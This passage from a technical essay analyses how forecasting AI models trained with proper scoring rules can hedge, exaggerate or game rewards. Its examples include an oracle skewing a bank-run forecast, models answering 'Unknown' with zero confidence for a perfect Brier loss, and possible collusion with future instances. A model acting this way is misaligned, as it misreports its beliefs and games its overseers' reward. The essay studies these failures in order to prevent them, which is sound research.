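It helps if the model is unsure which questions are checkable, because the expected penalty for hedging depends on how likely the model thinks grading is. If it thinks a question has a 0.1 percent chance of being graded, the honest report is still strictly best under the graded loss alone, but the expected penalty for reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8 is just 0.00009. A consistency weight of 0.018 is enough to cancel that penalty unless the developer increases the weight of the graded losses.

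The available labels can also be unrepresentative. In general, a forecaster scored only on graded questions does best to report the probability that the event happens given that the question gets a grade. Suppose the developer is twice as likely to check rainy days as dry ones, perhaps because people complain about the rain. A forecaster who believes 0.8 then does best to report

(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89

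Questions with deadlines can produce an extreme version of this. A question about whether two countries will sign a treaty by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time, but it usually cannot resolve "no" until the deadline passes. A developer who grades only the questions resolved by 2027 will see mostly events that happened, which rewards reports close to 1. Dividing each graded loss by the probability that it would be graded corrects the bias, but only if every outcome had some chance of being graded and the developer knows those chances.

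### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

One proposal for safe AI deliberately limits grading to rare episodes. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still influence the world, and a proper score may reward it for using that influence. Suppose that publishing a forecast r of a bank run makes the chance of a run 0.4 + 0.5r, because worried customers withdraw their money. A forecast of 0.8 would be exactly right, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. A forecast of 1 would raise the chance to 0.9, with an expected loss of only 0.10. The oracle scores better by exaggerating because the exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

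Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. It works in four steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
2. Usually people do read it, but the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before they see the answer.
3. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer.
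4. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

If e is the chance of an erasure, the expected reward is e times the expected proper score, as in random grading. The oracle therefore does best to report the probability the event would have if nobody read its answer. Hedging lowers its expected reward. Exaggeration does too, because an unread answer cannot frighten the bank's customers.

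Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the idea with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads a prediction, each company has a fixed profit. When people do read it, the actual profit is 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, the company makes 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true if people read it. The network learned only from erasures, and its error on unread predictions fell to zero. Its error on predictions that people read did not, since it had learned what profits would be without its influence.

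A user therefore gets an honest answer to a slightly different question. There is no difference for tomorrow's rain, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but the difference may matter a great deal for a bank run or a company's profits.

The design still depends on outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The developer must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

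Each erasure provides a label but leaves the user without an answer. At an erasure rate of 1 percent, collecting the 28 labels needed to distinguish an honest 0.8 from a constant 0.5 would take about 2,800 questions.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users never lose an answer, but the forecasts can be only as good as that model, which needs another source of information about what really happens. With real erasures, the automated grader supplies that information, but it would have to wait until 2050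 to grade a question about 2050.

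## Does training on outcomes that arrive later stop models from hedging?

Training on later outcomes restores the penalty for hedging, but only on questions that resolve in time for the developer to train on the answers. A Brier score computed a year late penalizes hedging as much as one computed the next day. Developers can get these outcomes by asking the model about future events and waiting, or by asking about past events that are missing from its training data.

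### Waiting for the answer

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model on its forecasts a day after it makes them. Each evening, the system draws on 72 websites to collect questions about the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84 to 85°F. The model searches the web and forecasts 500 of these questions, four times each. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and trains the model with a reward equal to minus the Brier loss. A response without a valid probability earns −1, the lowest possible reward, so the model can't avoid a penalty by refusing to answer.

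The researchers trained three small models for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved. The forecasts also became better calibrated, meaning events given a probability of 0.8 happened closer to 80 percent of the time. Some of the improvement may not reflect better judgment, because the models could find betting odds for some events while searching.

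Many questions still lack labels after a one-day wait. Over five days, an average of 35.65 percent of the questions had no outcome available when the system checked, for example because the website had not published it yet. The system discards these questions, which could bias the remaining labels if websites report some outcomes sooner than others.

Longer waits for outcomes also slow learning. If a developer asks a model to forecast events next year, the first reward arrives next year, when the developer may have already replaced that model.

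### Asking about the past

Most studies avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. A model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so a model released in July 2025 can't have been trained on the result of a September 2025 election. In 2026, a developer can ask the model to forecast that election and grade the forecast immediately.

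In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on roughly 100,000 questions, using the Brier score as the reward. They tested it on 1,265 other questions from Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. The original model had an average Brier score of 0.215. The combined forecasts from seven training runs scored 0.190, and a model trained with a different algorithm scored 0.192. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, while Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

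That model worked from information the researchers had collected in advance. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to do its own research. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, and used 1,028 Polymarket events from the following seven months. The model forecast most events on several dates, each time searching a news archive that contained only articles published by then.

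One outcome is enough to score all the forecasts of an event. A forecaster might honestly give rain on Friday a 0.6 chance on Monday and a 0.8 chance on Thursday, and the Brier score compares both reports with Friday's weather. In this way, the 1,028 events provided 3,965 forecasting tasks.

The table gives the results for events between March and May 2026. FutureX is a separate forecasting benchmark. The scores use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

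| Forecaster | Polymarket events | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| After training with one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| After training with several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Before training, the model did only a little better than a complete hedge that gives every answer the same probability. On the Polymarket events, training increased that advantage from 0.040 to 0.145.

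The model might have improved by finding better information or by turning information into better probabilities. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles and no search tools. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. They also had several models forecast from the articles that each version had found. The trained version's articles improved the scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning information into better probabilities. This doesn't show that the original model was hedging, because correcting overconfidence would also improve the score.

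### Leaked answers

A backtest works only if the model has no access to the outcome. If it does, training rewards forecasts near 0 or 1 that nobody could have justified with the information available at the time.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of leak, including one in which the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose a question from 2021 is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. A model that identifies the test as a 2025 backtest can rule out "yes", because the queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Another example comes from a dataset of questions that resolved by January 2024, which includes whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be "yes", since "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in that dataset resolved early in this way,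 and in another dataset at least 10 percent were trivial for similar reasons. Developers can prevent this by using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer.

Search engines also leak later information, because they rank even old pages using newer data. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

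A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff date. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and professed no knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on November 15. (It could have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit in October.)

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, measured how leaked answers harm training. They used a language model to write forecasting questions from news articles, and more than 40 percent of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once they removed the leaks, and after they also removed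 ambiguous and otherwise unsuitable questions, 10,000 questions worked better than 30,000 had. Their final dataset, OpenForesight, has about 52,000 questions.

Leaks can also come from other forecasters, because a model that finds the betting odds can copy them. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a search agent on Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. It hides the market's prices from the agent during training and filters out information from after the forecast date.

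### How far ahead can a backtest look?

A backtest can cover only the time between the end of the model's knowledge and the present. For a model released in July 2025 and trained in September 2026, that is about 14 months. In practice the horizons are shorter. *Do Your Own Research* sets its forecast dates 7 to 90 days before each question resolves. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts, meaning those made more than 14 days before the outcome.

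Training can shorten the horizon further. If a developer trains a model on events from January to December in order, the model has learned from the outcomes through November by the time it reaches the December questions, so it is practicing one-month forecasts. If the developer shuffles the questions instead, the model may learn who won an election before it forecasts who will win the primaries. Paleka and colleagues suggest that developers need some way to penalize memorizing what happened, so that the model learns only how to forecast. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between ordered and shuffled training, but they gave the model news articles from up to a month before each outcome, so their comparison is weak evidence about longer forecasts.

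Long horizons also provide fewer independent labels. Many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. In 2023, an honest forecaster might have given each party a 50 percent chance of winning and averaged over the two possibilities. A forecaster who assumed the right winner would have scored better on all those questions, and training on them would reinforce confidence that was right only by luck. A developer can use several periods with different major events, but each period needs a model whose knowledge ends before that period begins.

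For questions about 2050, a developer would need to score the forecast against something available sooner, such as a later forecast.

### How training can distort a proper score

The training algorithm can change the incentives even when the outcomes are correct and nothing leaks. Several of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

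That division can push forecasts toward 0 or 1. Suppose a model believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and half of its forecasts are 0.75 and half are 0.85. If it rains, the Brier losses are 0.0625 and 0.0225, so 0.85 does better by 0.04. If it stays dry, they are 0.5625 and 0.7225, so 0.75 does better by 0.16. The two cases balance on average:

0.8 × 0.04 = 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032

The model therefore has no reason to move. But the standard deviation is 0.02 if it rains and 0.08 if it stays dry, so dividing by it turns both advantages into 2. The average is now

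0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

in favor of 0.85. The same thing happens wherever the forecasts are centered, so the model keeps moving toward 1. In effect, the division has turned the Brier score into absolute error, for which the best report is 1 whenever the belief is above one half.

Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result, building on Bereket and Leskovec's work on yes-or-no events. With more than two possible answers, the division may also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. As training continued, Brier and logarithmic scores became steadily worse than those from training without the division, while the share of correct top answers stayed about the same. Leaving out the division avoids the problem, and Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues had both already left it out.

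A practical fix for the logarithmic score creates a smaller distortion. The loss has no upper limit, so a developer may set a floor that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which caps the loss at about 6.9. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.9995. If it stays dry, they lose 6.9 whether they reported 0.9995 or 1. If it rains, they lose 0.0005 by reporting 0.9995 and nothing by reporting 1. They therefore do better by claiming certainty, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. This affects only beliefs within about 0.003 of certainty, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 should still report 0.8. The main AlphaBet results use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

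Paleka and colleagues show, however, that wrong labels can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme reports. They cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search tool determined the outcomes. If 5 percent of labels are wrong in each direction, a forecaster who believes 0.99 does best to report about 0.94, and one who believes 0.8 does best to report 0.77. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them, as surrogate scoring does.

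### Answering "Unknown"

So far the question has fixed the event, such as rain tomorrow. Developers also ask open questions, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. The score then applies to the event "this answer is right", so the model chooses the event when it chooses its answer.

Suppose the model's best guess has a 0.3 chance of being right. If it gives that guess with confidence 0.3, its expected Brier loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it answers "Unknown" with confidence 0, it is still being honest, but its loss is 0 because "Unknown" is never the right answer. In general, an honest report has an expected loss of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right. A weather forecaster cannot change this loss, but the model can reduce it to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. A strictly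 proper score makes it optimal to report honest confidence in the chosen answer, but it doesn't reward choosing a good one.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

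This is 0.09 for the guess with a 0.3 chance, compared with 0 for "Unknown". Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give the answer it considers most likely and report its actual confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any bounded proper score if the reward for correctness is large enough. It fails for the logarithmic score, where no finite reward is enough for very unlikely answers.

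The RLCR experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, some or all of the relevant paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to be correct reached 63.0 percent accuracy. When its training continued with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which resulted in a perfect Brier loss of 0. RLCR reached 62.1 percent accuracy, almost as high as training only for correctness.

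The logarithmic score caused a similar collapse in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and then predicted another draw. When the reward was 1 for correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0. When the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, it guessed correctly 34.4 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse and reached 59.5 percent accuracy.

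*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of rewards for the loophole. The table gives some of its results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the paper's modified version of HotpotQA. In the first results column, giving up with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0.

| Reward | Expected reward for an honest answer at p = 0.3 | When does giving up pay more? | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
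|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | −0.21 | Unless p = 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.31 | p below 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + twice the Brier score | −0.12 | p below 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the Brier score counted twice, the model gave up mainly on hard questions, as the theory predicts. It lost more than half of its accuracy there but less than a sixth on easy ones. The same reward hardly affected accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

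Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that lack this loophole but differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. One gives c for a correct answer reported with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.039 and reporting 0.7 lowers it by 0.019, whereas under the Brier score both lower it by 0.01. The best report is 0.8 under either reward, but in practice rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to leave models less confident. The choice of score can therefore determine whether the remaining error is exaggeration or hedging if training stops before the model reaches the best report.

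### When the reward for trying is too small

In OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues trained a model with a reward they call the Brier score. Their version already includes the extra 1 for a correct answer and is identical to RLCR's reward. The model still answered "Unknown", with confidence near 0, on about 40 percent of its attempts, even though giving up did not increase its reward.

The reason is probably that p² is tiny for hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5 percent chance of being right, an honest answer earns an expected reward only 0.0025 higher than "Unknown". Random variation in the rewards can easily hide such a small difference.

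Chandak and colleagues added a second reward of 1 for correctness, which raises the expected reward for an honest answer from p² to p + p². For the guess with a 5 percent chance, that is an increase from 0.0025 to 0.0525. The extra reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent, and accuracy rose while the Brier score got no worse. Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had always reported a confidence of 0.

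A developer can avoid the loophole by fixing the possible answers in advance, as in a yes-or-no question. But this rules out questions whose answers nobody has thought of yet, which may be the most valuable to forecast.

### Does calibration carry over to other subjects?

Damani and colleagues trained models on either HotpotQA or math problems and tested them on other kinds of questions, including trivia, science and common sense. The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting answers into groups by confidence.

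| Training | Calibration error on the trained subject | Calibration error elsewhere | Brier score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Math, correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Math, RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on other subjects, but much less of the improvement carried over than the first column might suggest. A constant confidence of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25 on those subjects. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA did better than that, but the one trained on math did not.

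Most of the remaining problem was overconfidence. When the researchers sampled several different answers to the same question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 1, even though only one could be right. The models began out overconfident rather than hedging, so these experiments offer little direct evidence about hedging.

Calibration error is also a poor test for hedging. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives five favorites 10 percent each, including the eventual winner, and everyone else 0.5 percent. This forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five favorites won instead of one in ten, but their forecasts are far more useful. The second forecaster does get a better Brier score, with a total loss of about 0.85 compared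 with 0.99 for the first.

RLCR models tend to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which is a better sign that they are not just reporting a safe average. When tested on another subject, an RLCR model trained on HotpotQA gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68 percent of the time. The model trained only for correctness did so 50 percent of the time, the same as chance. That model looked well calibrated on one common-sense test only because it reported 85 to 100 percent confidence on everything and happened to get about 90 percent of the answers right.

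Chandak and colleagues found that training on OpenForesight's forecasting questions also improved calibration on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

Changing how a model gets its information can matter as much as changing the subject. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForesight method, then let it search for information itself. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, but on the Polymarket events it was 0.765, no better than the 0.731 before training. The method trains a model on articles that the developer supplies, and after training the model searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4.

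### Questions that never resolve

None of these studies measures honesty on questions that never resolve. Chandak and colleagues come closest in OpenForesight, where they ran the ten consistency checks on questions with resolution dates as late as 2028. They report that training reduced arbitrage violations by 44 percent, but the reduction in their detailed results is only 15 percent, from an average of 0.031 to 0.026. Violations of the negation check rose by 46 percent. Even a large improvement would not rule out hedging, because a forecaster who treats every event as a fair coin passes all ten checks.

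The tests on other subjects come closer to measuring honesty, since the researchers know the right answers and the model wasn't trained on those questions. But these studies didn't train models with a consistency reward that favored hedging on unlabeled questions, so the results show only how far calibration carries over when nothing in the reward opposes it. A developer could test that case by hiding the known outcomes for one category of questions, training on that category with a consistency reward while grading the others normally, and then using the hidden outcomes to check whether the model had started to hedge.

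## Can a forecast be scored against a later forecast?

A forecast about 2050 can't receive a Brier score until 2050, but forecasters can answer the same question again next month, when they know more. A scorer could then grade today's forecast by its distance from next month's. If the later forecast is honest and better informed, this penalizes hedging as much as scoring against the outcome would. But without outcomes, the score gives forecasters no reason to make the later forecast honest.

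### A later forecast in place of the outcome

Suppose a forecaster believes on Monday that the chance of rain on Friday is 0.8. A new weather map will come out by Thursday. With probability 0.75 it will raise the forecaster's belief to 0.9, and with probability 0.25 it will lower it to 0.5. The possible Thursday beliefs average

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

which is the belief on Monday. This holds for any forecaster who updates coherently, because someone who expects to believe 0.85 on Thursday already has reason to believe 0.85 on Monday. The expected evidence check relies on the same rule.

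Let p be Monday's belief, r Monday's report and q Thursday's forecast. If q averages to p, the expected squared distance between r and q is

Var(q) + (r − p)²

The first term is the variance of Thursday's forecast, which Monday's report can't change. The second is the Brier penalty for misreporting. In the example the variance is 0.03, so the expected loss is 0.03 for an honest report of 0.8 and 0.12 for a hedged report of 0.5. The difference is 0.09, the same as with real outcomes.

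The logarithmic score has a counterpart too. The cross-entropy between the two forecasts is

−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

Averaging over q replaces q with p. The result is the expected logarithmic loss from real outcomes, which is 0.500 for the honest report and 0.693 for the hedge.

A later forecast can even be a better reference than the outcome, because it contains less luck. Telling an honest 0.8 from a constant 0.5 takes about 28 resolved questions, but only about five if honest Thursday forecasts are the reference. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a similar benefit from first training a language model to predict Polymarket prices, which made training more stable because prices are less random than outcomes. The author later switched to outcomes because the prices introduced their own limits and biases.

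Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove a general condition in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. They call any forecast that stands in for the outcome a proxy. The squared score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true probability. No single proxy has to equal that probability. In the example, Thursday's forecast is always 0.9 or 0.5 and never 0.8.

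### What a biased reference does

If the later forecast is expected to average something other than the earlier forecaster's belief, the best report is that average. A hedged later forecast therefore rewards hedging in the earlier one. Suppose Thursday's forecaster reports the midpoint between 0.5 and their belief, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.5 stays at 0.5. A forecaster who believes 0.8 on Monday expects these reports to average 0.65, and so does best to report 0.65.

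A scorer who knew the exact amount of shading could correct for it, as with the faulty rain gauge. But a scorer can't tell from Thursday's reports alone whether 0.7 is a shaded 0.9 or an honest 0.7, and so generally needs outcomes to find the correction.

The experiment by Witkowski and colleagues shows where such a correction can come from. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. Their proxy was not a later forecast but an average of the forecasts people made in each question's first week, which they pushed away from 0.5 with the formula

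m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

where m is the average. An average of 0.7 becomes 0.84. The exponent of 2 had worked best in earlier seasons of the tournament, whose outcomes were known, so the proxy contained information from past outcomes even though it used none from the questions at hand. Scores based on it predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as true Brier scores did.

Witkowski and colleagues concede that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice. They think strategic forecasters are unlikely to know the bias and so unlikely to exploit it. That is reasonable for people in a tournament, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the bias by trial and error alone.

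EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even a crowd whose forecasts match those frequencies can be a biased reference for a particular forecaster. If the forecaster has evidence that the crowd will never see, the crowd's later forecast won't equal the forecaster's belief on average.

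The earlier forecast may also influence the later one. Suppose Thursday's forecaster reads Monday's report and then reports the average of it and their own belief. Monday's forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, but the reference now moves halfway toward whatever they report, which cuts the penalty for hedging to a quarter of its earlier size, or 0.0225. If Thursday's forecaster copies Monday's report, the penalty is zero.

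### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a payment scheme on this idea. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report there is some chance that the market closes. The final prediction then replaces the outcome, and the scheme pays all but a few of the forecasters according to the cross-entropy between their prediction and the final one. The last forecaster has usually been able to learn from everyone before them, so their prediction is a reasonable substitute for the truth.

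The random ending matters because the last forecaster has nobody later to be compared with. If forecasters knew who would be last, they would know whose report would go unchecked. With a random ending, each has to consider that someone better informed may follow.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, calls the name a misnomer. All trades go through an automated market maker, so the scheme is closer to sequential peer prediction than to a traditional market. It also shares peer prediction's weakness. If forecasters all expect the final prediction to be 1 whatever the evidence, they do best by predicting 1 themselves.

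The review is more skeptical of ordinary prediction markets that pay out at their own final price. It compares them to a bubble, since the asset has no value apart from what other traders will pay for it. The review also points out that a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate is no evidence for self-resolving markets, even though it paid out at final prices and correctly predicted 75 percent of the replications. The researchers paid traders this way because the replications took much longer than planned, and the traders had believed that real outcomes would determine their pay.

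### When one model makes both forecasts

An AI developer who wants quick feedback would probably use the same model on Monday and Thursday. The model's Monday forecast would then be scored against its own Thursday forecast, which has the same flaw as scoring a forecaster's whole record. The table gives the expected losses for four ways of reporting if the model believes on Monday that the probability is 0.8.

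| Monday's report | Thursday's report | Squared distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Honest (0.9 or 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | Honest (0.9 or 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | Always 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the squared distance, a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.03 better than honest forecasts, because the squared distance penalizes honest forecasts whenever they change in response to the new map. Cross-entropy penalizes a constant 0.5 heavily, but only by giving false certainty no penalty.

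The obvious remedy is to let the outcome grade the last forecast. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a chain of this kind. It is meant for a model that cares only about rewards it receives soon after answering. Such a model might forecast next week honestly but answer questions about next year with whatever looks impressive to a grader today. The proposal breaks a forecast of a November election into shorter ones:

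1. In August, the model predicts what it will say in September.
2. In September, it predicts what it will say in October. The developer grades the August answer against this one.
3. In October, it forecasts the election itself, and the developer grades the September answer.
4. In November, the result of the election grades the October answer.

Arun calls the final step essential because without it the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed. The final step requires the October answer to track the election. The September answer then has to track October's, and so on back to August. The model must also believe that the developer will make these comparisons. If it suspects a grader will judge the answer on appearance instead, it again has an incentive to sound impressive.

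### Why the later forecast should be a fixed target

Adding the outcome isn't quite enough, because the way the developer combines the steps also matters. Suppose the model minimizes the squared difference between the Monday and Thursday forecasts plus the squared difference between the Thursday forecast and the outcome. A constant forecast of 0.5 has an expected total of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts, so hedging again carries the usual penalty of 0.09.

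But the sum also gives the model a reason to be stubborn. If it reported 0.8 on Monday and believes 0.9 on Thursday, a Thursday report of q adds

(0.8 − q)² + (q − 0.9)²

to the part of the loss that it can still change. This is lowest at q = 0.85, halfway between the old report and the new belief. If the map lowers its belief to 0.5, the best report is 0.65. Moving only halfway reduces the expected total from 0.16 to 0.145, so the model does better by understating what it has learned.

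The solution is to treat the later forecast as a fixed target. Thursday's forecast then teaches Monday's, but the gap between them has no effect on Thursday's, which learns only from the outcome. This is how temporal-difference learning works, a method that Richard Sutton introduced in 1988 and that is now standard in reinforcement learning. For a chain of forecasts with no reward before the end, the update is

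new forecast = old forecast + α × (next forecast − old forecast)

where α is the size of the step. If α is 0.1, a Monday forecast of 0.8 rises by 0.01 when Thursday's is 0.9 and falls by 0.03 when it is 0.5. The first case is three times as likely, so the average change is zero and the forecast stays around 0.8. A hedged Monday forecast of 0.5 rises by 0.04 in the first case and doesn't move in the second, so it climbs toward 0.8 over many similar questions.

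Fixing the target stops the training update from pulling the later forecast toward the earlier one, but the model's own reasoning may still favor that shift. A model that optimizes its total reward over the week can improve Monday's grade by moving Thursday's report closer to Monday's. Arun avoids this problem by assuming that the model optimizes only near-term reward, and mentions collusion between a model and its future instances as a risk of uncertain size.

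The chain supplies a reward every month, but forecasts about 2050 still can't be compared with reality until 2050. Until then, if every forecast in the chain is 0.5, every difference is zero and the update changes nothing. A developer could train the model on chains that end sooner and hope that honest reporting carries over to longer ones, as with any other training on resolved questions.

### How small hedges add up

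Long chains can also magnify small biases. The raters described earlier slightly dislike confident forecasts, which moves the best report from 0.8 to 0.79 when it is scored against the outcome. Suppose these raters influence every forecast in a chain of 12 monthly forecasts, and little news arrives, so the model's belief stays near 0.8. The last forecast is 0.79. The one before it is scored against 0.79, so its best report is 0.78, and the first forecast in the chain is 0.68. With about 30 forecasts, the first would be 0.5.

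Arun notes that this steady bias grows linearly along the chain under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score. Arun is fairly optimistic about correcting it, because every link produces a visible error that training can penalize. This is right if the bias is a leftover tendency of the model that nothing rewards, but training will preserve a bias that comes from the reward itself, as with the raters. Each link, including the last, has a bias of only 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the expected squared loss. The chain never compares the first forecast of 0.68 with the outcome, so none of its comparisons reveals the full drift of 0.12.

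### Tests of belief updating

A scorer might instead test whether the model changes its forecasts rationally, whatever the size of the changes. Two tests do this without outcomes. One uses the rule from the weather map example, that future beliefs should average to the present one. Statisticians call a quantity that follows this rule a martingale. If a forecaster's reports are a martingale, nobody can use today's report to predict whether the next one will be higher or lower.

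The second test comes from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. It compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. For a change from r₁ to r₂, the movement is (r₂ − r₁)² and the uncertainty removed is r₁(1 − r₁) − r₂(1 − r₂). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(r₂ − r₁)(1 − 2r₁)

If r₁ does not help predict how the forecast will change, this quantity averages zero. Too much movement suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news, and too little suggests that they give their earlier beliefs too much weight.

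A hedger can pass both tests by shrinking every belief toward 0.5 by the same factor. With a factor of one half, the forecaster in the example reports 0.65 on Monday and either 0.7 or 0.5 on Thursday. The Thursday reports average 0.65, so the changes are still unpredictable. The table gives the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty, first from Monday's report to Thursday's, then from Thursday's report to the outcome.

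| Reports | Monday to Thursday: movement | Monday to Thursday: uncertainty removed | Thursday to outcome: movement | Thursday to outcome: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Shrunk by half | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before Friday, shrinking divides both the movement and the uncertainty removed by four, so they remain equal. A forecaster with weaker evidence could honestly give the same shrunk reports, so the tests can't distinguish weak evidence from withheld evidence. The outcomes reveal the difference because it rains 90 percent of the time after a report of 0.7. The final change is therefore predictable, and the movement is less than the uncertainty removed.

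A constant forecast of 0.5 passes the movement test even when outcomes are included, because a jump from 0.5 to 0 or 1 has a movement of 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. A proper score would still penalize this hedging.

### The Martingale Score

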